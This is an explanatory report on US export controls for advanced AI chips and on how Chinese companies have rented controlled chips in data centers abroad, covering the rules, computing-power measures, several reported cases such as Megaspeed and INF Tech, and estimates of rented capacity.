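# Access to controlled AI chips and model weights through rented and shared data centers

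## What does it mean to divert computing power without moving a chip?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run artificial-intelligence models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules. When it revised them a year later, BIS (2023) justified them by saying that China's government wants the chips for AI models that could improve weapons and surveillance systems. A Chinese company that cannot get a license to buy these chips can instead rent time on them in a data center in another country.

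A customer can rent the computing power of a chip in another country without the chip being shipped across a border. The customer, or tenant, sends a program and its data over a network to the provider, the company that operates the data center or cloud. The provider's chips run the program, and the tenant downloads the results. The usual name for this is remote access. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes it as use of the computing power of chips in another company's data center, with no hardware, software or technology passing to the customer.

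Rentals fit poorly into the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, because the EAR cover items that go to somebody, whether through export from the United States, reexport from one foreign country to another, or transfer within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that a provider of computing capacity fell outside the EAR because it was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by WilmerHale. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026 (the November 2026 rule), now makes the treatment of some exports depend on who will use the chips remotely, but it still applies to exports. A chip in a Virginia data center stays in the country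 even when its user is abroad, and an article in the National Law Review (2026) reads the rule as leaving such chips out.

Renting chips also differs from smuggling them in practical ways. Nobody can recall a smuggled chip, which works for its new owner until it wears out. A provider can cut off a tenant in minutes if it finds a reason to, and it can check its invoices and login records. But customs officers have no shipment to inspect, and a tenant can rent a thousand chips for a month without finding a building, a power supply or engineers to install them.

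A tenant can train a model on rented chips and then copy its weights, the numbers the model learns in training, to the tenant's own computers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule removed the EAR's entry for controlled weights. An intruder or another tenant can also steal weights that a company keeps on a shared machine.

### What the chip controls restrict

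A controlled chip is an AI chip, or a server containing one, that needs a US license for some destinations or customers. The simplest control is based on destination. Under the October 2023 rule, an exporter needed a license to send controlled chips to any country in the EAR's Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also on one of two lists of US partners. The most important group here is D:5, which covers the countries under a US arms embargo: China, Russia, Iran and 19 others, by the National Law Review's count. China includes Hong Kong for this purpose, according to the law firm alert Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Macau is not in the group, so the rules name it separately.

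Other controls depend on end use, meaning what the buyer will do with the item. Building a supercomputer in a D:5 country is one use that can require a license.

The control most relevant to renting depends on where the recipient is headquartered. Suppose that in late 2023 a company in Singapore ordered a thousand advanced chips, and that its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of owners, was headquartered in Shenzhen. Singapore was on none of the three lists, so the sale required a license because of the parent's headquarters, not the destination. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips are going to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or to one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Such a company is a restricted company, wherever its own offices and staff are. Adding a holding company in Luxembourg between the Shenzhen parent and the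 Singapore company would not remove the license requirement. Knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller who suspects the truth and chooses not to check could still be violating the rule.

BIS wrote the test with data centers in mind, fearing that Chinese companies would set up clouds or servers in third countries and continue training their models there. Its example was a Chinese cloud company with a data center abroad, which buys chips, while a Chinese company that rents from a Malaysian cloud does not. The 2023 rule covered chips "for" a restricted company but, according to the National Law Review, did not specify whether delivering computing power as a service counted.

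The test also depends on facts that a seller may have trouble finding. In 2023 BIS asked the public how it should define a company's headquarters and whether exporters could get the information they would need. As worded, the test leaves out some companies with Chinese shareholders. If a Chinese fund owns 30 percent of a Malaysian firm whose ultimate parent is Malaysian, the firm is not a restricted company, although under the November 2026 rule sellers are expected to look into ownership and control more widely.

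Enforcement has also wavered. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, its January 2025 rule on worldwide access to AI chips, which opened the way for sales to Chinese firms outside China. About a year later, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the department issued guidance that it would enforce the license requirement for companies headquartered in China, even when they were located elsewhere. The guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had.

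### How the rules measure computing power

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by total processing performance (TPP). The October 2023 rule gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models consist largely of this arithmetic. The industry counts each step as two operations, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips generally work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length offsets this. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts.

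Nvidia's H100, a widely used data center chip, performs 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second at 8 bits. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 at which the October 2023 rule controls a chip on TPP alone. Chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more can also be controlled if their TPP is high for their silicon area. BIS does not count the faster speeds that manufacturers often advertise for sparse matrices, in which the chip can skip many zeros.

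TPP leaves out memory, so the H200, a later Nvidia chip with much more memory, has the same TPP as the H100. TPP also measures a rate, so it doesn't account for how long a rental lasts. Eight H100s for a year and 730 H100s for four days offer a tenant the same number of operations, but the four-day rental has about 91 times the aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP of all the chips. Aggregate TPP is a sensible measure for large training runs, which need many chips working together, but a weaker guide to how much work a tenant gets done over a long contract. The November 2026 rule nonetheless sets its threshold in aggregate TPP, at 12 million.

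### What a provider knows about its tenant

A license determines who may receive a chip, but other people may still log in to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) addresses this even for certain chips that may be exported to China. As one condition of export, the Federal Register text requires the recipient to screen its customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

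How well a provider can do this screening depends a good deal on the type of rental. Contracts vary, but the usual arrangements are as follows.

At a large cloud such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, a tenant can open an account online and rent chips by the hour. The provider owns the hardware and runs the software that divides it among customers. It knows the name and payment details on the account, the network addresses the tenant logs in from, and how many chips the tenant uses and for how long. It does not normally read the tenant's programs or data. The provider can learn little from a name and a credit card about the tenant's ultimate parent company, which the headquarters test depends on.

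Cloud providers also sell through resellers, which sign up customers, bill them and may manage their accounts. The provider can still see activity on its machines, but its records may name the reseller instead of the user. If the sale passes through two resellers, there may be no single company that holds both the usage records and the user's name. This is one reason the November 2026 rule covers indirect access, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains as including access through an intermediary.

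A neocloud, a cloud company that specializes in renting out AI chips, may lease a whole cluster to one tenant for months or years. It has to negotiate a contract of that size and will want to know whether the tenant can pay, so it tends to know its tenant better than a large cloud knows the holder of a small account. But it may know less about what the tenant computes, because the tenant often installs its own software on the bare machines and leaves the neocloud to look after power, cooling and repairs. If the tenant sublets part of the cluster, the neocloud may not find out.

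In colocation, the tenant brings its own servers and rents only space, power, cooling and a network connection. The data center operator knows who the tenant is and how much electricity the cabinets draw, but may not know which chips are inside. Ordinary export controls apply directly to the tenant, because someone had to ship the servers to it, and a restricted company would have needed a license to receive them. But the tenant may itself be a cloud company with its own customers, in which case the operator has no direct contract with the people using the chips. WilmerHale reads the November 2026 rule as covering anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including a data center operator that had no part in importing it.

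The provider does not routinely learn what the tenant is computing in any of these arrangements. BIS was aware of this gap in 2023, when it asked cloud providers how they would identify a customer developing a large AI model.

### Smuggling, open rental and concealed rental

In export control, diversion means passing a controlled item to a party that is not authorized to have it. People who write about AI chips use the word for several different things, and a measure that works against one may do nothing about another.

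Smuggling is the plainest case of diversion, and it involves moving the chips. A buyer in a third country orders chips, declares that it will use them there, and sends them on to China without a license. That reexport is illegal whatever the new owner does with the chips. The November 2026 rule requires a license for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to address this risk. A reliable way to check a chip's location would expose the smuggling.

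In an open rental, by contrast, a restricted company rents chips abroad under its own name and deceives nobody. The National Law Review article describes Chinese companies of the mid-2020s as unable to buy the most advanced chips lawfully but apparently able to rent them. It suggests that they had little reason to smuggle chips when a service seemed to comply with the law as the government then enforced it. This is a lawyer's inference, offered without figures, but a company that can rent openly does avoid the legal risk of smuggling. Only a legal restriction would stop such a rental. Better identity checks would not, because the provider already knows who the customer is. Whether the practice counts as diversion at all depends on whether such a restriction existed at the time.

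In a concealed rental, a restricted company gets its computing power through an intermediary, such as a newly registered company with a local director, a friendly firm that lets it use its account, or a reseller that doesn't disclose the customer's name. The chips stay where the exporter said they would be, so a location check finds nothing wrong. The provider doesn't know the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. It may have been deceived, or it may have chosen not to ask.

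Some deals are hard to classify. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 5,000 chips because a Chinese company has promised to rent all of them for five years. The Malaysian company owns the chips and the tenant uses its real name, so on paper this is a sale to an unrestricted buyer followed by an open rental. But for most of the chips' useful life, the tenant has nearly everything a purchase would have given it. BIS now treats such a deal as an export for the tenant. It reads the 2023 headquarters test as having already required a license wherever a restricted company remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deals of this kind "significant but contestable".

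## How have Chinese companies rented chips they may not buy?

In six cases reported between August 2024 and November 2026, Chinese organizations used, or tried to use, controlled chips that belonged to someone else. Journalists uncovered five of the cases through public tenders, trade records and anonymous sources. The sixth is based on a social-media post by a White House official. By late November 2026, no authority had announced a finding that any of these rentals broke US export law, although one of the companies was under criminal investigation.

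Some of the organizations are on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a license to send these parties items covered by the EAR. A Chinese company that is not on the list is still not free to buy controlled chips, because the headquarters test applies to it anyway.

### University and institute tenders, 2023 and 2024

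State-linked bodies in China publish tenders, which are notices inviting bids for something they want to buy. For an August 2024 report, republished by VOA as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents from the preceding year. It found at least 11 Chinese entities that had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon Web Services (AWS) as the provider, though they dealt with Chinese intermediary companies rather than AWS itself.

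Most of the sums were small. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to servers running H100s and A100s, the H100's predecessor. The intermediary Yunda Technology supplied the account. The Southern University of Science and Technology, also in Shenzhen, paid a local supplier 196,000 yuan for four months on a single server with eight A100s, according to Reuters' list of all 11 entities, published by ThePrint. That is about $1.20 per chip per hour.

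Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College, a vocational college, paid 85,000 yuan for an AWS account that would, according to the tender, give it access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s. At $1.20 per chip per hour, that would have rented 4,000 chips for about two and a half hours. AWS told Reuters that the tender was mostly for skills training and that the small cloud portion used no restricted chips. The sum is more consistent with AWS's explanation than with a large training run.

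In March 2024, the Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China made a much larger request, for 500 servers with eight A100s each. Renting those 4,000 chips at the same price would cost about $115,000 a day. Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management won the contract. Reuters could not determine which cloud provider was behind the contract, and neither party commented. The United States put the university on the Entity List that May over quantum computing and its involvement in China's nuclear program.

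Tsinghua University planned to spend almost half a million yuan on ten or more eight-chip servers and gave the contract to Beijing Parallel Technology. China National Knowledge Infrastructure, which runs the country's largest academic database, wanted a three-year account with A100 access. In these cases, too, Reuters identified a Chinese supplier but no foreign cloud. The supplier may have resold capacity from abroad or rented out A100s already in China, so not all 11 tenders are clear evidence of overseas rental.

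Three of the 11 sought access to models rather than chips. The National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA, which works on chip-design software, spent 600,000 yuan on an overseas AWS account to use Claude 3, a model from the US developer Anthropic. Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens for OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Providers bill by the token, a unit of the text a model reads and writes. The carmaker Chongqing Changan looked for a reseller that could set up similar accounts. Such customers send questions and get answers but do not control the chips. Anthropic said it did not allow use of Claude within China. OpenAI said it did not support its own services there and that Azure OpenAI followed Microsoft's policies.

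Some tenders may not have led to purchases. Zhejiang Lab, a state-run institute, planned to spend 184,000 yuan on AWS because it could not get enough computing power from Alibaba for its language model, but told Reuters it had not gone ahead. Reuters could not confirm this or determine whether the China Coal Research Institute obtained the four A100 servers it wanted.

AWS said it complied with all applicable US laws, including trade laws. Microsoft did not respond. After Reuters contacted Amazon, the company added notes to dozens of its Chinese-language posts saying that some services were unavailable in its China regions, and took down several promotional posts. Reuters reported that this kind of cloud access did not violate US rules at the time, and mentioned no enforcement action against any of the parties.

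Anyone reading the Chinese databases could learn that Shenzhen University wanted H100s, but AWS might have seen only Yunda Technology's account.

### Training data flown to Malaysia, 2024 and 2025

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a much larger rental, in which an unnamed Chinese AI developer rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at an unnamed Malaysian data center. The Journal did not give the number of chips, but at the common eight per server it would be about 2,400. According to the article, which Mint republished, four of the company's engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March with 60 hard drives holding 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model.

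The engineers took drives because they expected an internet transfer to last months. At 100 megabits a second, sending 80 terabytes takes 74 days. They had spent more than eight weeks in China preparing the data and the training program, because large changes would be hard to make once the data had left. They brought home only several hundred gigabytes, including the model's weights. Sending that much at the same speed would take less than a day.

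The developer had used the data center before, in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, Nvidia and its vendors began auditing the end users of their chips more strictly. The data center then asked the developer to contract through a Malaysian company instead, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur. The corporate registry lists three Malaysian citizens as its directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

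On this account, the data center knew who its tenant was. It had proposed the new contracting company, which hid the tenant from the chip suppliers and their auditors. A rule requiring providers to identify their customers would therefore have helped only if the data center also had to report what it knew to someone else.

The account comes from people involved in the planning and from the registry document. The Commerce Department and Malaysia's trade ministry did not answer the Journal's questions. Days later, the ministry said it was "verifying the matter", according to an AFP report carried by Fortune (2025). Later coverage of the case does not mention the ministry announcing a breach.

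The Journal found other signs that this was a regular business. A Beijing technology firm had taken over a lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data center had originally meant for an American cloud company. An investor described putting $5 million into a fund that bought hundreds of Nvidia servers after lining up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia. By November 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training models in Southeast Asian data centers, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

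### INF Tech and the Jakarta racks, 2025

The Wall Street Journal named the parties in its next investigation, published on 12 November 2025. The date comes from a notice by the law firm Mayer Brown, *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* (2025). The newspaper quoted Thea Kendler, a partner at the firm who had run export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden.

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, rented Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes how the chips got there, based on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a Californian company that builds AI servers. Aivres sold 32 racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. Each rack was a GB200 system with 72 chips from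 Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100's generation, so the racks held 2,304 chips in total. They were installed in Jakarta by October 2025.

According to the Journal's sources, Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had found INF Tech as the customer and INF Tech had signed a contract with Indosat. Representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai, where INF Tech's founder heads an AI institute, reportedly took part in the negotiations. Indosat, an Indonesian company, owned the hardware throughout, but the order of events makes it look as if Indosat bought the racks on INF Tech's behalf. Under BIS's later reading of the headquarters test, the outcome would depend on whether INF Tech used more than half of the data center's computing power.

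PC Gamer, citing the Journal, reports that the Chinese server maker Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company, but the corporate-data firm WireScreen calls Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur. Aivres does not publish its ownership. The United States put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 over its supposed work on military supercomputers. Because Aivres is based in California, it could buy Nvidia's chips without the license that Inspur would have needed.

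INF Tech said it did no research with military applications and complied with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive said foreign customers faced the same rules whether they came from the United States or China. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received any shipments. Lawyers quoted in the coverage considered the deal legal, and the coverage mentions no official finding that it was illegal.

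The Journal placed the racks at Indosat's site in Jakarta, and this and the other evidence contradict PC Gamer's claim that the chips went to China.

### Tencent and Datasection in Japan, 2025 and 2026

Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, is reportedly a customer of Datasection, a Tokyo company that moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure in 2024. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Datasection had won more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer for a significant share of its 15,000 Blackwell chips. People familiar with the deal told the newspaper that the customer was Tencent and that it dealt with Datasection through a third party, as quoted by Wccftech. Benzinga (2025), relaying the same article, says the chips Tencent was using were in a data center near Osaka.

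Barron's, the US financial weekly, also named Tencent. Its source had learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. The two newspapers may have relied on the same people, and neither produced a contract naming Tencent.

Datasection's own disclosures confirm much of the rest. It announced an order for 1,250 servers with 10,000 B300 chips, a later Blackwell model, for a site in Sydney. Datasection's chief executive said the cluster would serve one of the world's largest cloud providers, according to Lee and Chen's *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster*. The company's financial results name the intermediary as NauNau Japan, a business partner in Tokyo. NauNau Japan accounted for 30.5 billion yen of revenue in the year to March 2026, essentially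 all of Datasection's AI infrastructure revenue, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. Datasection says it cannot name the end customer because of confidentiality obligations.

Chief executive Norihiko Ishihara replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," when Barron's asked about Tencent, according to Asianet Newsable. Nvidia said that winning business from such cloud providers was critical to American technology leadership.

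Datasection described its customer as one of the world's largest cloud companies, so it presumably knows which one it is. The intermediary therefore seems to have kept the name out of public filings but not hidden it from Datasection. If Tencent is the customer, the arrangement is probably an open rental with a confidentiality clause. The deal also shows that Chinese companies have looked for chips outside Southeast Asia, in Japan and Australia, which are both close US allies.

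### Megaspeed in Singapore and Malaysia, 2023 to 2026

Megaspeed is the largest of these cases and the hardest to classify. US officials have looked into whether the company helped Chinese companies get around the rules by renting them chips, sent some of the chips on to China, or did both.

Megaspeed began as the overseas operation of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud business whose owners include China's central government and several local governments. 7Road split off the operation, based in Singapore, in 2023. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) gives the fullest public account of what followed, based on trade records, site visits in four countries and more than 30 interviews. Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in early 2024. Between June 2024 and June 2025, Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology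 worth nearly $2 billion. One shipment in June 2024 contained $25.4 million worth of servers with H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

Most of the hardware came from Aivres, the Californian company that later supplied the Jakarta racks. Megaspeed placed the chips in data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China. A human resources manager in Megaspeed's Singapore office told the newspaper that most of the company's clients were Chinese.

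Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported between 2023 and November 2025, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. That is more than the $2 billion figure, but both could be correct, because the $2 billion covers one subsidiary over a single year.

#### Who controlled the company

If Megaspeed had still been a Chinese subsidiary, its purchases would have needed a US license. Nvidia decided that it was not one. An Nvidia spokesman told the Times in October 2025 that Megaspeed was "wholly owned and operated by a company based and headquartered outside China" and had no Chinese shareholders.

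Corporate records support the point about ownership. They show that a shell company owns Megaspeed, and that a Singaporean director of Megaspeed owns the shell company. But this director was based in Shanghai, so the company's decisions could still be made there. The human resources manager said that most of the directors lived in China and seldom visited. When a reporter went to the Singapore office, two employees were there.

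The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, a Reuters report from November 2026, cites Singapore filings that record financing from Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary, to Speedmatrix. Business Today's *US moves to blacklist Singapore AI firm at centre of Nvidia scandal* mentions reports that Alibaba has also been one of Megaspeed's largest customers. If both are right, Alibaba helped finance a company in the same group as Megaspeed, which rented it chips. The arrangement would then look more like the deal in Jakarta than an ordinary cloud service open to any customer. The reports do not give the size of the financing or what Speedmatrix spent it on. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

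#### Whether the chips moved

In September 2024 a BIS official visited a data center in Malaysia that Megaspeed used. Three people familiar with the inspection told the Times that officials were worried to find Nvidia equipment still in boxes, because some companies show goods to inspectors and then ship them elsewhere. Unopened boxes are weak evidence of this, since a company still filling a data center will also have them. The same people said that US officials suspected some of the chips had gone to China but lacked conclusive evidence.

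Nvidia said its staff had visited Megaspeed's facilities several times, most recently in the week of the article, and had found no evidence of diversion. It called Megaspeed "a small commercial cloud", like many others that the rules allow. It also confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, but did not explain why.

Part of the explanation came out a year later, on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce and Justice Departments issued a joint statement on their investigation (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). Commerce had opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. So Nvidia was publicly defending a customer it had stopped supplying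 four months earlier. A seller may drop a customer simply because investigators are asking about it, so the two positions are compatible, but the defense is weaker evidence that Nvidia had no concerns.

In June 2025, US agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed said that Huang left in August 2025, that its business was lawful and that it complied with US export controls. It has since hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

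Singapore has come closest to publishing a conclusion. Its police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations in server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue. The Associated Press reports in The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that these investigations concern servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia, which may then have gone somewhere other than the exporter declared. Malaysia is conducting its own inquiry into whether chips left the country. These inquiries are about where the hardware went, so they will not settle whether the rentals were lawful.

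#### The Entity List decision

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason from the rule: a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced computing items. BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion had happened. Some coverage is less precise, such as The Standard's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, which describes US authorities as alleging that Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

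Apex Enterprise Solutions is among the seven. According to a description cited in the Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*, the other six companies are widely seen as affiliates of Megaspeed. One of them belongs to Alibaba, according to Reuters's reading of the Singapore filings.

Suppliers now need a license to send the seven companies anything covered by the EAR, and BIS will presume that it should deny applications. Shipments already in transit have a 30-day grace period. The requirement covers goods sent to the companies, so it does not by itself shut down the servers they already have.

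Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that the listing changes much even for new chips. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. BIS attaches a designation called Footnote 4 to some entries on the list, which makes them cover more foreign-made products, but it did not attach it to Megaspeed's entry. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already brings advanced AI chips under the EAR wherever they are made. If so, the listing does matter for controlled chips, because it replaces an ordinary license review with a likely refusal. McGuire's objection would still apply to slower chips outside that rule.

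In March 2026, in a case about smuggling rather than rental, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and prosecutors say a substantial portion reached China. The defendants have not been convicted. By contrast, the public record on Megaspeed contains no formal accusation that particular people sent hardware to China.

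The publicity seems to have increased demand for rentals. In early November 2026, three people told Reuters that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions. One large Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to reserve capacity, and smaller laboratories were considering approaching providers in Southeast Asia.

### Moonshot AI and the servers in Thailand, 2026

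The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company on X of distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, in this case those of Anthropic's Fable. He also wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", and had probably used them to train its models. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3* quotes the sentence about chips from a Bloomberg report. GB300 systems use a later version of the Blackwell chips installed in Jakarta.

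To "access" chips in Thailand could mean renting them from a Thai provider, openly or otherwise, while to "acquire" servers means having the hardware, which would have required a license even in Thailand. It is unclear whether Kratsios meant one set of servers or two. Thairath, a Thai newspaper, took him to mean that Moonshot possessed the servers and that they had been used in Thailand. In that sentence, Kratsios named no seller or provider, gave no number of chips, and qualified his claim about training with "likely."

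The distillation charge is more detailed. Quartz (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that Moonshot had an internal platform that let it switch between methods of accessing US models to avoid detection. Evidence for that claim would not show where Moonshot got its chips, since a company can query a model over the internet without owning or renting a GB300.

Moonshot had not responded when Park (2026) reported the accusation in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable*. In *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, Schwartz reports that a BIS spokesperson confirmed a formal investigation into whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot were getting access to advanced US chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government was considering adding Moonshot to the Entity List, and an administration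 official told Schwartz that talks about a listing were preliminary. An allegation from a senior official deserves some weight because he may have seen intelligence that he cannot publish. But outsiders can check less here than in the Jakarta case, where reporters could name each company in the chain and count the racks.

### How the cases compare

In the table, a user counts as concealed only if someone involved in selling or renting the chips, and not just the public, did not know who the user was.

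| Case | Open rental? | Concealed user? | Moved hardware? | Official position, from public reports to late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese universities and institutes; AWS, Azure and unnamed providers | In part: the buyers published their tenders | Possibly: providers may have known only the intermediary | Not alleged | No breach reported |
| Unnamed AI developer; Malaysian data center | Open to the data center | Yes: the Malaysian company hid the tenant from chip suppliers | Not alleged; data and a trained model crossed the border | Malaysia said in June 2025 that it was verifying the report |
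| INF Tech; Indosat in Jakarta | Yes | No sign of it | One outlet suggested it, but the racks were in Jakarta | No breach reported |
| Tencent (reported); Datasection in Japan | Probably, through an intermediary | Apparently only from the public | Not alleged | No breach reported |
| Chinese customers; Megaspeed in Malaysia and Indonesia | Reported | Disputed: the doubt is about who controls the provider | Suspected, without conclusive public evidence | US criminal investigation; inquiries in Singapore and Malaysia; Entity List for risk of diversion |
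| Moonshot AI; unnamed party in Thailand | Unclear | Unclear | Possible, if "acquired" means that Moonshot took possession of servers | BIS investigation confirmed in July 2026 |

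## How much computing power is rented this way?

Chinese companies rent between 0.7 million and 1.2 million H100 equivalents of computing power abroad, according to most estimates published in 2026. The same estimates put this at from a fifth to more than a third of all the computing power available to China. An H100 equivalent is a unit for adding up different chips. Aqib Zakaria, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. A B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, counts as about 2.5. Anthropic was using roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to a November 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk.

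### The estimates

The most widely quoted figure comes from an October 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP attributed 24 percent of China's AI computing power to remote access and about 22 percent to smuggled chips, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report by ServerNews, gives the underlying quantities as about 1 million H100 equivalents of remote access in a total of 4.6 million. That total combines Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and remote access. Since 24 percent of 4.6 million is 1.1 million, the "1 million" is probably rounded.

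IFP expected remote access to grow to 2.8 million H100 equivalents out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. That is 32 percent, which Singh reports as "one-third" in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The forecast came out before the November 2026 rule, so it is best read as an estimate of growth without the rule. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by ChinaTalk, had expected slower growth, with overseas leasing by China's largest cloud companies doubling to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029. The two forecasts use different units, and newer chips do more work per watt, but IFP expected rentals to nearly triple in little more than a year.

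Zakaria's April estimate, which also counted chips by source, was 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with 90 percent confidence that the true figure lay between 1.8 and 4.8 million. Legal imports, at about 460,000, were the best documented because the sellers are public companies. The range was wide mainly because of remote access and smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts remotely accessed chips at about 1 million, or 36 percent of the total. The remote estimate came from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

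A day later, a companion article in ChinaTalk also arrived at 2.8 million by estimating how much computing China needs. Running all of China's AI services would require 237,000 H100 equivalents working around the clock. The article divided this by 55 percent, its estimate of the share of their capacity that such chips use, and added 128,000 for training, which gave about 558,000. It then assumed that only 20 percent of China's chips are in operation at any moment and divided by 0.2 to get 2.8 million. The authors had not shared their results beforehand, but the match is weaker confirmation than it looks because the article considered anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible for the share in operation, and those values give totals of 5.6 million and 1.9 million. The method also produces no separate figure for rented chips.

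King set bounds on the rented amount instead. For the upper bound, she started with about 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds left 16 million, and excluding what US frontier laboratories use left 11 million. She estimated that about 9 million were open to commercial renters. Chinese tenants would reach the upper bound only by renting all 9 million, so it is a poor guide to how much they actually rent. The lower bound, 670,000, is the sum of rentals reported by journalists and companies. King thought the true figure was probably close to the lower bound if those reports were accurate.

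ChinaTalk's November analysis used a new model and put remote access at about a fifth of China's supply. It also calculated that rented clusters provided about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, a third of the computing power that China can use to train the most advanced models. This calculation counted only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. The authors call their numbers illustrative.

### Why the shares differ

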